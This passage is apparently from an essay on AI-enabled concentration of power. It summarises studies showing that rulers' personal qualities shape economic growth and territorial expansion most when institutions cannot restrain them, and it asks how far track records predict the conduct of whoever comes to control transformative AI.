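A controller's own wishes matter much only if leaders differ from one another. Comparing leaders is difficult because countries often change leaders in response to events, such as a recession. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying 57 national leaders who died in office from illness or accidents between 1945 and 2000. They left out assassinations, which might have had economic causes. For each death, they compared economic growth in the five years before and after, and checked whether the change was unusually large for that country.

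The changes in growth were larger than chance would explain. On a conservative estimate, a leader who is one standard deviation better than average raises growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year. Among autocrats, the figure was 2.1 points. An economy that grows at 5.1 percent a year instead of 3 percent is about 50 percent larger after twenty years. Jones and Olken detected no effect in democracies, and the effect was strongest among autocrats who ruled without political parties or a legislature. China's growth averaged 1.7 percent a year under Mao and 5.9 percent afterward.

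Economic growth did not consistently rise or fall after autocrats died, and neither the leader's age nor his time in office predicted which way it would change. This is some evidence against the idea that power steadily corrupts rulers, although a ruler can become much crueler without slowing the economy. The sample is also small, so the study could have missed a modest effect in democracies.

Evidence from a very different period supports the same conclusion. *History's Masters* (Ottinger and Voigtländer, 2025) studied 339 European monarchs who ruled between about 1000 and 1800. Royal families married their relatives without knowing that inbreeding could impair their children's minds, so how capable a country's monarchs were varied almost at random. Carlos II of Spain, whose parents were uncle and niece, was as inbred as a child of siblings.

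Ottinger and Voigtländer estimate that a monarch who was one standard deviation more able expanded the country's territory by 16 percent during his or her reign. Where parliaments limited the monarch's power, ability made almost no difference.

Both studies found that a ruler's personal qualities matter most when nobody can restrain the ruler. Someone who controlled transformative AI and needed no supporters would be in that position. However, neither study measured kindness or self-restraint.

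### What a track record is still worth

A track record reflects both what people wanted and what they had to do to keep their position. AI would change what they have to do, so the most useful evidence comes from cases where they were free to choose. The detentions in Xinjiang and the NSA's secret collection of phone records are therefore better guides to conduct with AI than China's restraint toward Taiwan or Truman's toward the Soviet Union.

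The records of institutions also become less useful as power becomes more personal. Two centuries of American elections are good evidence that the system can remove bad presidents, but all those presidents needed other people's cooperation. If a president no longer needed it, his own character would matter more than the record of his 40-odd predecessors. The same is true of a company whose chief executive could do without his staff. The individual's record therefore becomes more important, but for the US government nobody knows who that individual will be.

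Even a long personal record doesn't show how a candidate would act without needing anyone's help, because none of them has ever been able to. Most of them are also still competing for their position, which is when selectorate theory predicts the best behavior.

People in 1885 had some evidence about Leopold besides his social reforms. He publicly presented his African venture as philanthropy, though *The king's most eloquent campaigner* (Vandersmissen, 2011) calls it a "so-called 'philanthropic' project". He had also complained openly that the Belgian constitution limited his power. That complaint was a better clue than his reforms to how he would rule the Congo, where those limits would not apply. He kept the Congo until 1908, when foreign protests and the Belgian parliament forced him to give it up.
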